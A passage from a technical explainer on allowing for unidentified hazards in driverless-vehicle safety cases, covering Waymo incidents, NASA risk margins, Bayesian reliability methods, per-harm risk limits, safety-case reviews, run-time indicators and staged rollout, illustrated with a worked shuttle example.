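Roadworks may be another underestimated hazard. In spring 2026, Waymo suspended freeway service in the San Francisco Bay Area and three other places while it reviewed how its cars handle construction zones. The suspension followed a passenger's report that a robotaxi had driven through an active freeway work zone, according to SFist's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026). A developer would be expected to list construction as a hazard, since it is an ordinary part of driving, but the hazard is greater on a freeway, where cars travel faster and workers may be standing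 close to the lane.

SFist also describes a CNN review of government records, lawsuits, complaints and videos documenting hundreds of incidents. Waymo's cars allegedly entered construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians, got in the way of emergency workers or drove into flooded streets. These reports can help identify kinds of scenario that might be missing from a hazard list. They are a poor basis for estimating how often such incidents occur, because people film and report odd behaviour by a driverless car far more readily than the same behaviour by a human driver, and nobody has counted the uneventful encounters.

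Suspending freeway service reduces the risk even before engineers know what went wrong, because it narrows the operating domain. An update keeps the cars on the road, but it depends on engineers having found the cause. Waymo chose an update for the school bus problem, and the violations continued.

### What outsiders cannot check

Most operators do not publish their safety cases, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer missed a hazard or knew about it and accepted the risk.

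Even simple counts can be hard to obtain. At a hearing in January 2026, a judge asked Waymo's lawyer whether the number of cars that had stopped in the San Francisco blackout was confidential. The lawyer said it was, because anyone who combined it with a map of the dark signals could work out how heavily the company used its fleet (California Public Utilities Commission, *Prehearing Conference* transcript, 2026). Three weeks later, Waymo voluntarily released the number of stops but reserved the right to claim confidentiality in future. The city still lacks the location and duration of each stop, which it needs to work out whether the cars blocked fire stations or hospital routes.

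Journalists have tried to fill such gaps with city data. According to Futurism (2026), the magazine *Fast Company* obtained data from San Francisco's Traffic Management Center and used it to examine the demands that driverless cars place on city staff. Records like these can show what the cars did and how much work they caused, but not what the developer expected.

At least three explanations for why Waymo's cars blocked streets during the blackout fit the public facts. Waymo may never have considered a citywide outage. It may have considered one but underestimated how many cars would ask for help in the same hour. Or it may have estimated demand fairly and accepted blocked streets on a rare evening in exchange for extra caution at dark signals. The first would call for a better search for hazards, and the second for a better model of demand. The third is a judgement about how much disruption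 a city should tolerate, and San Francisco would presumably have wanted a say in it.

A hazard log entry from before December 2025 could settle the matter if it showed how large an outage Waymo had planned for, how many requests it expected and how many staff it assumed would be on duty. The 737 MAX inquiries were able to get such documents from Boeing only after 346 people had died.

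## Can the missing risk be allowed for in the numbers?

A developer preparing a first release may suspect that its risk figure is too low. It cannot add scenarios that nobody has identified, but it can add an allowance for them. Suppose the town will accept at most 2 × 10⁻⁶ harmful events per hour from the driverless shuttle. The developer's total of 8 × 10⁻⁷ is 40% of that limit, so the shuttle meets the limit only if the missing risk is no more than 1.5 times the known risk.

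Engineers at NASA have proposed increasing the calculated risk, either by a fixed factor or by a formal estimate of the risk from unknown causes. Statisticians start with a deliberately pessimistic belief about the system's safety and update it with operating experience. Some vehicle engineers set limits on each kind of harm before they look for causes.

### A margin on top of the known risk

Space projects routinely hold back a reserve of money, time and permitted mass, because early estimates of all three tend to be too low. Benjamin and colleagues list four large NASA programmes whose costs grew to between 3 and 4.6 times the original estimate. They point out that safety policy did not require a similar reserve for calculated risk. In 2014, NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel called for such a reserve, warning that the actual risk of the agency's new rocket and crew capsule could be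 much higher than the calculated risk, especially on early flights.

Dezfuli and colleagues explain how such a margin would work. NASA sets a safety threshold, the highest total risk it will tolerate on the first flights. Analysts subtract a margin for unknown and underappreciated risk, and the risk they calculate must not exceed the remainder. As flights reveal hidden problems, the margin shrinks and the tolerable total risk falls towards a stricter long-term goal.

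Benjamin and colleagues give the margin as a multiple of the known risk, so that:

total risk = known risk × (1 + margin ratio)

The recommended ratios come from the histories of rockets, reactors and other machines described earlier. In the table, "new technology" also covers new combinations of existing technology, designs scaled up beyond what engineers understand, and tightly connected parts.

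| Margin ratio | Conditions | Driverless shuttle's total, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights or similar cycles of use, and signs that the risk has levelled off | 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| About 1 | No new technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, inclusive management | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| About 2 | New technology and moderate time pressure, with cost and schedule at least equal to safety and a tendency to hierarchy | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
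| About 2 | New technology and significant time pressure, but safety comes first and management is inclusive | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| About 4 | New technology and significant time pressure, with cost or schedule at least equal to safety and a tendency to hierarchy | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Up to 9 | Technology well beyond existing knowledge, extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule, strict hierarchy | Up to 8.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

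The shuttle relies on new technology, so its ratio should be at least 2 and it fails the town's test. For the shuttle to pass with a ratio of 4, the developer would have to halve the known risk to 4 × 10⁻⁷.

The ratio can be 2 or 4 depending on whether an assessor calls the time pressure "moderate" or "significant". Assessors also have to judge whether the company really puts safety first, and a developer assessing itself has a reason to be generous. Benjamin and colleagues offer the ratios as typical magnitudes, not rules for every project.

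Benjamin and colleagues use a ratio instead of a fixed amount because many safety improvements also reduce unidentified risks. After the loss of *Columbia*, for example, NASA began scanning the Space Shuttle for damage in orbit, which protected crews against damage from tiny meteoroids as well as foam strikes. They acknowledge that a narrow fix doesn't have this wider benefit.

The ratio gives the wrong total risk after a narrow fix. Suppose the driverless shuttle has a margin ratio of 4, so its known risk is 8 × 10⁻⁷ and its missing risk is 32 × 10⁻⁷. The developer fits a door lock that removes only the boarding scenario, which reduces the known risk to 5 × 10⁻⁷. Applying the same ratio gives a missing risk of 20 × 10⁻⁷ and a total of 25 × 10⁻⁷. But the lock does not change the missing risk, so the total should be 37 × 10⁻⁷.

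A ratio also penalises a developer for finding hazards. If the team instead finds a hidden hazard worth 2 × 10⁻⁷, the known risk rises to 10 × 10⁻⁷ and the calculated total rises from 40 × 10⁻⁷ to 50 × 10⁻⁷, although the shuttle is no more dangerous than before. The developer can avoid this by setting the margin as a fixed amount before the search begins, then moving the risk of each newly found hazard from the margin to the known risk.

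A margin of this size would not make up for a badly wrong calculation of the known risk. If the shuttle's brakes share a power supply, as in the earlier example, the corrected total is 206 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, but even the largest ratio in the table would raise the developer's figure only to 80 × 10⁻⁷. Benjamin and colleagues also restrict their ratios to systems that have a full analysis and a known risk in line with experience of similar systems, so the ratios would not apply to a system whose only analysis is a three-row table.

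### A branch for unknown causes

Everett and Dezfuli include the missing risk in the fault tree. Under an event such as "the system fails", the analyst adds an OR gate with one branch for the known causes and another labelled "unknown causes". The second branch has no parts from which to calculate its size, so the analyst infers it from a belief about the total.

Let PK be the probability of failure from known causes, PU the probability from unknown causes and PT the total. If the two sets of causes are independent, inclusion-exclusion gives:

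PT = PK + PU − PK × PU, and therefore PU = (PT − PK) / (1 − PK)

Suppose the analysis gives known causes a probability of 0.1, but engineers familiar with similar systems believe the total is 0.3. The unknown causes then have a probability of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. This is more than 0.2 because known and unknown causes will sometimes occur together. If the engineers' total were lower than the known risk, the formula would give a negative probability, showing that their belief contradicts the analysis.

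The analyst can also start from the completeness factor, the fraction of the total risk that the analysis has captured. Everett and Dezfuli use an average of 0.3 in their example. For the driverless shuttle, that gives:

total risk = 8 × 10⁻⁷ / 0.3 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This is again above the town's limit, but it does not independently confirm the result from NASA's margin. In presenting the method, Everett and Dezfuli describe 0.3 as roughly consistent with NASA's guidelines for a new system developed under moderate to significant time pressure. A completeness factor of 0.3 is equivalent to a margin ratio of 2.3, and both are based largely on the same history.

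The full method uses probability distributions because neither the total risk nor the completeness factor is known exactly. The analyst states a belief about the total before seeing the analysis, then updates it with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. In the worked example, the initial belief has a mean of 0.3. The analysis gives 0.1, and dividing this by a completeness factor of 0.3 gives a total of about 0.33. The updated mean is 0.32. A manager who looked only at the analysis could have accepted a risk about three times as high as the analysis showed.

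The result depends heavily on the belief about the total risk. Everett and Dezfuli reply that most new systems evolve from older ones, so engineers usually have some idea of what is plausible. Rocket failure rates have historically levelled off at about 1 in 200 launches, so a new rocket is unlikely to do better than 1 in 500. They add that someone with no belief about the total would have no reason to suspect that causes were missing.

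A new rocket can be compared with the long shared record of earlier rockets, but the right comparison for a driverless shuttle is less clear. If the shuttle averaged 10 miles an hour (an invented figure), Waymo's rate of 0.81 injury crashes per million miles would equal about 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the developer's analysis would have captured 10% of the total. With the human rate of 6.44 per million miles, it would have captured about 1%. The developer could fairly object that its shuttle is slower than a car and that other drivers cause many of these crashes. Each objection leads to a different total, and the formula can't be used to choose between them.

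The assumption that unknown causes are independent of known ones matters little at the top of the tree, because the analyst starts from the total probability. In the example where known causes have a probability of 0.1 and the total is 0.3, the probability of unknown causes can range from 0.2, if they never coincide with known ones, to 0.3, if they are present in every known failure.

Independence matters much more at lower levels of the tree. Suppose the developer applies a completeness factor of 0.3 to each brake, which raises its failure probability from 0.001 to 0.0033. Multiplying the two brakes' probabilities, which assumes they fail independently, gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. But if one-tenth of each brake's unknown failures came from a cause that disables both, the pair's failure probability would be about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, 22 times higher. Everett and Dezfuli allow an unknown branch at every level,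 so the analyst can also add one for the pair to represent unknown shared causes.

Adding branches at several levels can lead to double counting, because a completeness factor for the whole shuttle already covers causes missing from its subsystems. If the developer applied a factor of 0.3 to each subsystem and again to the whole shuttle, the total would be 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour instead of 2.7 × 10⁻⁶.

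Everett and Dezfuli raise doubts about a different kind of dependence, between the known and the unknown risk. Poor safety management could make both larger than expected, so an analyst who has underestimated one has probably underestimated the other. They do not solve the general case, and in their example they assume that the two uncertainties are completely correlated.

One fair criticism is that the method mostly returns the belief the analyst put in. Its advantage over a simple multiplier is that evidence can change the estimate of unknown risk. A long run of successful operation makes frequent unknown causes less likely, even though it barely changes the estimate of known risk. The analyst can also give a larger unknown branch to an untried obstacle detector than to an ordinary door motor, and direct testing to where hidden causes are most likely.

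### Starting from the least favourable belief

A Bayesian calculation normally needs a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before any testing. Few engineers could justify one. They may have grounds to say they are 90% confident that the rate is below their target, but not to say how the other 10% is spread over worse rates. When a test produces few or no failures, those unsupported details can determine the result.

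In conservative Bayesian inference, the analyst states only the beliefs that evidence supports, considers every prior distribution consistent with those beliefs, and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to automated vehicles, whose tests may include some failures.

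Suppose the driverless shuttle's developer is 90% confident, before passenger service, that the true rate is no higher than its target of 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and wants to be 95% confident that the rate is within the town's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁶. If the shuttle runs for n hours without a harmful event, the least favourable prior puts 90% probability on exactly 8 × 10⁻⁷, the worst rate that still meets the target. It puts the other 10% just above 2 × 10⁻⁶, where a shuttle that breaks the limit is most likely to have a clean record. Under this prior, hours without a harmful event distinguish shuttles that meet the limit from those that break it as slowly as the developer's stated belief allows.

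The initial odds that the shuttle is within the limit are 9 to 1, and the developer needs 19 to 1. Each possibility predicts a clean record with probability e^(−rate × n), so:

9 × e^((2 × 10⁻⁶ − 8 × 10⁻⁷) × n) = 19, and n = ln(19/9) / (1.2 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 620,000 hours

| Starting point | Clean hours needed | Time for 100 shuttles | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
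| 90% confident of meeting the target | 620,000 | 15 months | 61% |
| 50% confident | 2.5 million | 5 years | 14% |
| 10% confident | 4.3 million | 8 to 9 years | 3% |
| Upper-bound method, with no prior belief | 1.5 million | 3 years | 30% |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for deaths on American roads. A developer that starts out 90% confident that its automated vehicles are 100 times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe. If it starts out 10% confident, it would need 476 million. The RAND method described earlier requires 275 million. The 69 million figure does not show that RAND made a mistake, because "95% confidence" means something different in each method.

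If the shuttle's developer thinks that rates as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour are possible, a single harmful event raises the requirement from 620,000 hours to about 4.2 million. The least favourable prior now puts the 90% at 10⁻⁹, because a nearly perfect shuttle would hardly ever have had the event, so the event counts heavily against the claim. Oddly, the developer needs more evidence simply because it has allowed that the shuttle might be excellent.

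The prior that is least favourable for one question can be too favourable for another. After 10,000 clean hours, the two-rate prior in the shuttle example gives an expected rate of 9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the prior put its 10% probability at about 10⁻⁴ instead, the expected rate would be 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, about five times as high, and the prior would still match everything the developer had stated. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that this kind of mistake always errs towards optimism. An operator who wants to know the chance of a year without harm needs a different calculation. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities of future operation without failure.

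The basic formula also assumes that each hour is an independent trial with a constant failure rate. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, adapt the method to cases where one failure may make the next more or less likely. Software updates are harder to handle. Zhao and colleagues tested models that use past failures to predict improvement. They used 51 months of Waymo data, with 528 occasions when a human driver took over. After correction, several of the models gave similar forecasts. But Zhao and colleagues would not use them to approve a safety-critical system, because the latest update could have made the software much worse and the forecasts would not reflect that until the next failure.

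Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that an assessor can try to use records that don't distinguish between types of failure conservatively and still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. They consider a monitor that either accepts the driving software's plan or intervenes. In their illustration, it makes 50,000 decisions, twice intervening needlessly and twice failing to intervene when it should. A log that recorded only "four failures" would leave an assessor unsure how many were dangerous. Even a detailed log requires some guesswork, because after the monitor has braked, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened if it had not.

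The method's main strength as an allowance for missing risk is that operating hours, unlike an analysis of listed scenarios, can expose hazards nobody thought of. Its weakness is that it depends on the developer's initial 90% confidence. If that confidence comes from the three-row table and the table is incomplete, the confidence is too high, and the method cannot detect this. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that brings the vehicle to a stop. They acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to justify prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels that automated vehicles need.

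### Limits for each kind of harm

Even if we can never list every cause of accidents, we can make a list of harms that is complete by definition, because every accident either injures somebody or does not. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, use this fact to set safety requirements for automated vehicles.

They first divide consequences into classes, such as light injury, severe injury and death, and give each class a maximum frequency. They then sort all possible incidents into types that do not overlap and leave nothing out, for instance by who is involved and at what speed. Each type's share of the permitted frequency becomes a safety requirement. For every class of consequence, the contributions from all the incident types together must stay below the limit.

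Suppose the town divides its limit for the driverless shuttle, 20 × 10⁻⁷ harmful events per hour, among three classes. The developer could allocate it as follows, with every figure in units of 10⁻⁷ per hour:

| Incident type | Permitted frequency | Light injury | Severe injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a pedestrian or cyclist below 10 km/h | 10 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Hits a pedestrian or cyclist at 10 km/h or more | 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
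| Every other harmful incident | 6 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| **Total** | **18** | **12.2** | **4.9** | **0.9** |
| **Town's limit** | **20** | **14** | **5** | **1** |

If crash data showed that 40% of the slow collisions caused severe injuries, rather than the assumed 30%, the severe-injury total would rise to 5.9 and exceed the limit. The developer would then have to make slow collisions rarer or reduce severe injuries elsewhere. Warg and colleagues add that keeping totals within limits is not enough, since nobody would accept an allocation in which all the permitted deaths were of children because children are harder to detect.

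The approach suits automated vehicles because their decisions affect which situations they face. A car whose brakes have weakened is dangerous if its driver expects full braking, but an automated vehicle that can measure the loss may drive more slowly. A requirement to avoid collisions lets engineers choose the solution, whereas a list of situations written in advance may be based on the wrong one.

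Warg and colleagues' method makes the safety requirements complete by listing every type of harm, but the evidence that the vehicle meets them can still leave out causes. Suppose the market-stall mirror from the earlier example misleads the shuttle, which hits a shopper at walking pace. The first row of the table covers that accident, even though nobody had thought of the mirror. But before release, the developer also has to show that such collisions will happen less than once in a million hours. If it does this by adding up the rates of known causes, the total will omit the mirror. Warg and colleagues acknowledge that engineers still have to analyse scenarios when they design the system.

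The third row of the shuttle's table, "every other harmful incident", guarantees that the list is complete, but it is too vague for engineers to design or test against. Warg and colleagues want each type to provide useful input for more detailed requirements, and they find it difficult to define incidents that a vehicle causes among other road users. One such incident would be the death of an ambulance patient because stopped robotaxis blocked the street, which a classification built around collisions could easily miss.

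Listing harms first has two advantages. An accident from an unforeseen cause counts toward a limit as soon as it happens, so the operator can tell, even without knowing the cause, that the system may fail to meet a requirement. The limit also applies to all causes together, including broken parts, software errors and sensors that perform poorly in fog, which separate standards would otherwise cover.

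### BMW's limits for driving in traffic jams

Werling and colleagues describe how BMW applied a similar idea to its traffic-jam system, which works at up to 60 km/h. It is the company's first Level 3 system, a type that can call on the driver to take over. For each level of injury, the rate with the system switched on, multiplied by a safety factor greater than 1, must be lower than the rate for human drivers. The comparison leaves out collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent.

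In one of their simplified examples, human drivers in such traffic cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. A safety factor of 5 would require the system to stay below 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. A NASA margin ratio of 4 would have the same effect, so a developer who used both without noticing the overlap would allow for the missing risk twice.

Engineers then list dangerous combinations of traffic scenario and vehicle behaviour, whatever the cause, and give each a share of the permitted risk. They ignore rain at this stage, for example, if it makes poor braking more likely but does not change the harm from a collision. Each hazard leads to one of three decisions:

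- The engineers can accept the risk. A tree falling just in front of the car would cause about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour, 0.4% of the human rate in the example, so they leave it alone.
- They can change the product. If automatic lane changes would require an unrealistically low failure rate, they remove the feature.
- They can set a safety requirement. A stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane once every 50 hours, and hitting it would be fatal in one case in ten. To keep such deaths below one in a billion hours, the system may miss the vehicle only once in two million encounters.

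No practical test programme could check the last figure directly, so BMW's engineers use the methods described earlier to estimate how often the sensors fail together. They then simulate the whole system and compare the combined risk from all the scenarios with the limit.

The list of scenarios can still be incomplete. Werling and colleagues write that in hazard identification "No approach known to us can claim completeness", even for a system that works only in traffic jams. They try to reduce omissions with several search methods and data from vehicles on the road. But if the listed scenarios use up all the permitted risk, none is left for a scenario the engineers missed. The safety factor can cover missed scenarios only if it is large enough and has not already been used for another purpose.

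The simulated total also leaves out ordinary software bugs, one of the main sources of failure. Werling and colleagues know of no broadly accepted way to measure software reliability statistically, so BMW's engineers control bugs through the development and testing practices in ISO 26262. This may work well, but it doesn't produce a number to add to the total. Warg and colleagues' proposal for a single limit covering all causes would have the same problem.

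### Are such numbers worth having?

Some safety researchers doubt that analysts should calculate total risk for such systems at all. Andrew Rae, Rob Alexander and John McDermid have argued that there is too little evidence that quantitative risk assessment in general is fit for its purpose. Its defenders blame bad results on bad analyses, but that defence is useful only if reviewers can recognise a bad analysis before an accident exposes it, which may take decades when accidents are rare.

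This criticism applies to the margins too. Benjamin and colleagues support each ratio in their table with the programmes from which they derived it: Delta for the ratio of 1, Atlas for 2 and the Space Shuttle for 4. Data from these programmes cannot show whether the same ratios would have predicted the missing risk in a different system. A fair test would assign a ratio to a new system before launch and compare the prediction with the system's record many years later.

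Leveson objects to assigning failure probabilities to software because a program doesn't wear out like a brake pad. It does what its engineers wrote every time it receives the same input. Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs suggests that the probability is still meaningful, because inputs vary and a fixed program has a definite failure rate for any given mix of them. But the developer of a new shuttle doesn't know that rate, and has to guess how often fog, mirrors and market stalls will occur. Missing one type of input can make the estimated rate far too low. Leveson's objection is therefore stronger against a probability calculated before release than against one measured in long use under stable conditions.

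Those who favour a margin reply that leaving it out is also a guess. Benjamin and colleagues argue that ignoring the margin amounts to assuming the missing risk is small. Everett and Dezfuli make the same point to critics who complain that their method needs too many estimates. They say a standard analysis needs fewer only because it assumes the analyst knows every cause of failure, which is the most optimistic assumption available.

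The reply is convincing against a developer who publishes a total of 8 × 10⁻⁷ and compares it with a limit. If that developer has no evidence that its list of hazards is complete, almost any reasonable margin is better than zero. The reply is less convincing against Leveson, because someone who never calculates a total has not set any part of it to zero. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, take a middle position. They expect developers to release vehicles before they have enough data to be highly confident of safety, and would base the release decision on testing, engineering rigour and safety culture, with a firm commitment to act on feedback from the road.

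A developer can also use a margin without claiming to know exactly how large it should be. The driverless shuttle meets the town's limit only if the missing risk is less than 1.5 times the known risk. Among NASA's categories for new systems, only the one with no new technology and little time pressure has a ratio of missing to known risk below 1.5. The developer would have to explain why its shuttle belongs in that category, or reduce the known risk until the choice of category no longer affects the decision. If the known risk were 10⁻⁷ per hour, the missing risk could reach 19 times the known risk before the shuttle broke the limit, so it would not matter whether the ratio was 2 or 4.

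## What can developers and regulators require beyond a number?

A margin in the risk figure allows for a missing hazard, but it gives the shuttle's engineers no reason to visit the Saturday market or trace the wiring of the two brakes. So developers and regulators also set rules for how people write, check and update a safety case. Safety engineers have long disagreed about whether safety cases make the people who work on them more careful or less careful.

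### The dispute over safety cases

Nimrod XV230 caught fire in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that leaking fuel had most likely ignited on a hot-air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently produced a safety case for the aircraft that left about 40% of the listed hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave traced the poor work to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

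Leveson makes similar criticisms of safety cases. Besides raising confirmation bias, she objects that developers often write the case after finishing the design. Removing a hazard at that stage is expensive, so they are under pressure to argue that it doesn't matter. She also objects that the work can become a paperwork exercise that changes nothing about the system.

Hawkins accepts that these problems happen but blames the process rather than the format. He wants developers to start the safety case early and treat each claim as a proposal until they have challenged it. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but he recommended making them shorter and calling them "risk cases", to remind authors that their job is to manage risk, not to assume safety.

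Hawkins answers the complaint about timing well, because a doubt raised during design can still change the design. His answer to confirmation bias is weaker, because the people who write the claims also write the first challenges to them. Engineers who are sure that a remote operator can always stop the shuttle may not think of strong objections, so his method also includes an independent review.

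### Writing the doubts down

Hawkins distinguishes two ways to challenge a claim. A rebuttal is evidence that the claim is false, while an undercutting challenge is a reason to think the evidence does not support the claim. Suppose the shuttle's safety case claims that the two brakes fail independently. A service record showing that both failed after a power fault would rebut the claim. Finding that engineers had always tested the brakes on separate power supplies would undercut it, because those tests could not have revealed a problem with a shared supply.

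Developers can respond to a challenge to a safety case in five ways. They can show that the challenge is wrong, change the design or the argument, justify their confidence in the disputed item, give the operator a duty such as regular maintenance, or monitor the system for signs of trouble.

In Hawkins's insulin pump example, one challenge is that the hazard log may be incomplete. Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions to their materials, and the log omits this hazard, which is direct evidence that it is incomplete. The developers add the hazard, justify the process that produced the log and create a way for users to report new hazards. The last two steps matter because a log that lacked one known hazard may lack others.

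In Assurance 2.0, an approach developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, safety case authors also list the defeaters (doubts about the argument) that they have not fully answered. Whoever approves the system then has to decide whether the remaining doubts are acceptable.

The doubt "the hazard log may be incomplete" applies to every system, so it is useful only if it leads to something specific, such as "nobody has analysed market days". Such doubts, called defeaters, are easier to use for hidden dependencies than for missing hazards. For every pair of safeguards, developers can write "one event could disable both" and look for one. They can do the same for two arguments that rely on one simulator. The technique still depends on people thinking of the right event and on reviewers noticing a poor answer.

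### Reviewers who make their own list

The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had failed to check BAE Systems' work properly before supporting its acceptance. A requirement for an independent signature would not have prevented this.

A stronger requirement would be that reviewers list the hazards themselves before seeing the developer's list. Reviewers who read the shuttle's three scenarios first will naturally check those three, and are less likely to ask about the market than reviewers who start with only the design and the route.

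Reviewers also need documents that help them find dependencies, such as wiring diagrams, supplier contracts and staff rotas. A rota might show that one remote operator covers both requests from shuttles and the emergency telephone. The review itself has a hidden dependency if the reviewers test the shuttle in the developer's simulator.

### Listing decisions as well as failures

SACE, the method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, includes a stage for finding hazardous scenarios. It focuses on decisions, because an automated system has no driver on board to handle situations the designers did not expect. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Safety of Autonomy* that in complex surroundings, people can realistically identify hazards only one scenario at a time.

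Engineers break a task into steps and mark each point at which the system has to choose an action. They then combine the real situation, the situation as the software represents it, and each available choice. One of the method's examples is a car approaching a roundabout where there may be a cyclist. For the shuttle, four of the combinations would be:

| Is a cyclist there? | Does the software detect one? | Decision | Possible outcome |
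|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Enter | The shuttle hits the cyclist |
| Yes | No | Enter | The shuttle hits the cyclist |
| No | Yes | Stop | A car hits the shuttle from behind |
| Yes | Yes | Wait | The cyclist is safe, but the shuttle may block the road |

Engineers leave the second column out of the final list because a wrong detection is a possible cause of the hazard, not part of it. This merges the first two rows into one hazardous scenario, which helps prevent double counting. The last row reflects SACE's own table for a mobile robot, which marks "stop and wait" as a possible obstruction hazard, so an analyst who follows the method cannot end every scenario at "the vehicle stops".

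The method helps much less with dependencies, because it leaves the search for common causes to other safety work. It also covers a single system before deployment and does not explicitly address several systems working together. A team could apply it well and list the hazard of one shuttle blocking a junction, but miss the hazard of 52 shuttles waiting for the same two operators.

The argument that the list is complete has its own dependency, because SACE's template supports both of the argument's claims with the same analysis report. The claims are that engineers have analysed the decisions correctly and that they have considered the system's interactions with its surroundings. An omission in the report could weaken both. SACE adds a separate validation step, in which an independent expert reviews the list or engineers do further analysis, for instance by simulation. That step protects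 against omissions only if the reviewer relies on more than the same report.

### Testing an assumption while the system runs

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard, includes safety performance indicators. Each indicator pairs a measurement with a threshold to test whether a claim in the safety case still holds. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the developer has to find out why and correct the system or the safety case, even if nobody was hurt.

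For the shuttle, one such claim could be that a vehicle waiting at a junction gets an answer from a remote operator within two minutes. In the earlier example, two operators could together answer 120 requests an hour, or 20 every ten minutes. The claim therefore assumes that the fleet of 100 shuttles, which sends about eight requests every ten minutes on an ordinary day, will not keep sending more than 20.

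The indicator is the number of requests in each ten-minute period, and the developer has to choose a threshold. If ordinary requests arrive at random, the false alarms would be:

| Threshold in ten minutes | Chance of a false alarm in one period | False alarms for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 15 requests | 2.4% | About two a day |
| 20 requests | 0.04% | About one a month |

Staff would soon learn to ignore two false alarms a day, so the developer chooses an alarm threshold of 20. In a blackout, the fleet initially sends 250 requests an hour. The count would reach 20 about four to nine minutes after the traffic signals failed, depending on how much of the ten-minute period was left. By then, roughly 7 to 16 shuttles would be standing still, compared with 52 if nobody acted.

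Crossing the threshold triggers a response that the developer has fixed in advance:

- The dispatch software stops assigning trips, and shuttles finish at their next stop and pull off the road until only 40 are running. In a blackout, those 40 would send 100 requests an hour, which two operators can handle.
- Engineers mark the two-minute claim as unsupported and investigate the cause.
- The full fleet returns only after the developer has changed something, for example by putting five operators on call or reducing the number of requests, and has updated the safety case.

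The shuttles must be able to pull off the road without a remote operator, or the response will lengthen the queue it is meant to shorten.

The indicator can expose a missing hazard because it doesn't require anyone to know the cause. A marathon, or a software update that makes the shuttles too cautious, would trigger it just as a blackout would. But it would not detect the loss of the data connection, because requests would stop arriving and the count would fall to zero while the whole fleet stood still. The developer could add an alarm for periods with no requests. Such periods should occur by chance only about seven times a year.

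An indicator also tests only an assumption that somebody has written down. If the safety case includes "operator intervenes" without specifying how many operators or how quickly, engineers have nothing to measure.

### Expanding in stages

A developer can limit the harm from missing hazards by starting with a few vehicles in a small area and expanding only if they perform well. It should write down beforehand what results would make it stop expanding, because a developer with customers waiting will find reasons to excuse a bad month.

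Suppose 20 shuttles run for three months, or 25,000 hours in total. The developer considers one serious near miss per 20,000 hours acceptable and will stop expanding the service after four near misses. A fleet that just meets the standard has about a 4% chance of being stopped unnecessarily. A fleet with four times as many near misses has a 73% chance of being stopped, so there is about one chance in four that the developer will expand a service that isn't safe enough. A limit of three would stop more fleets that fall short of the standard, but also more that meet it.

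California introduced a staged system for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a light vehicle needs 50,000 test miles with a human driver before it can operate without one. A heavy vehicle needs 500,000, of which only 100,000 must be in California. Applicants must also submit a structured safety case covering hardware, software and operational readiness, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

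The mileage requirement can reveal serious faults but cannot show that a vehicle is as safe as a human driver. Even 50,000 miles without an injury crash would give an upper bound of 60 such crashes per million miles, about nine times the human rate in Waymo's comparison. The test driver will have prevented some crashes, so those miles are weak evidence of how the vehicle would perform without one.

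Small stages can fail to reveal dependencies. With 20 shuttles, the two operators would receive only 50 requests an hour during a blackout, the same as on an ordinary day with the full fleet. Up to 48 shuttles could go through a blackout without a queue building up. Expanding to 100 would create a queue in a blackout, even though the smaller fleet's good record would seem to support the expansion. Before each expansion, the developer has to work out which shared services will carry more load and test them at the new size.

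### Failing a shared service on purpose

The most direct way to find out how a fleet behaves without its data connection is to disconnect it. Computing companies already run similar tests on their own services. Netflix made the practice well known by switching off its servers during working hours, when engineers were available to fix any problems.

The shuttle's developer could first simulate 100 shuttles connected to the real control-room software, then disconnect 20 real shuttles on closed roads. The engineers would record where each one stops, whether an ambulance could still pass, and how long the last shuttle takes to return to service. They would repeat the test with the town's power supply, the map server and half the remote operators unavailable.

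Such a test can reveal a missing hazard, such as all the shuttles reconnecting in the same second and overloading the server again. It can also reveal a dependency. If the telephone line for emergency services runs over the same network as the vehicles, firefighters could not call when the shuttles most needed to be moved.

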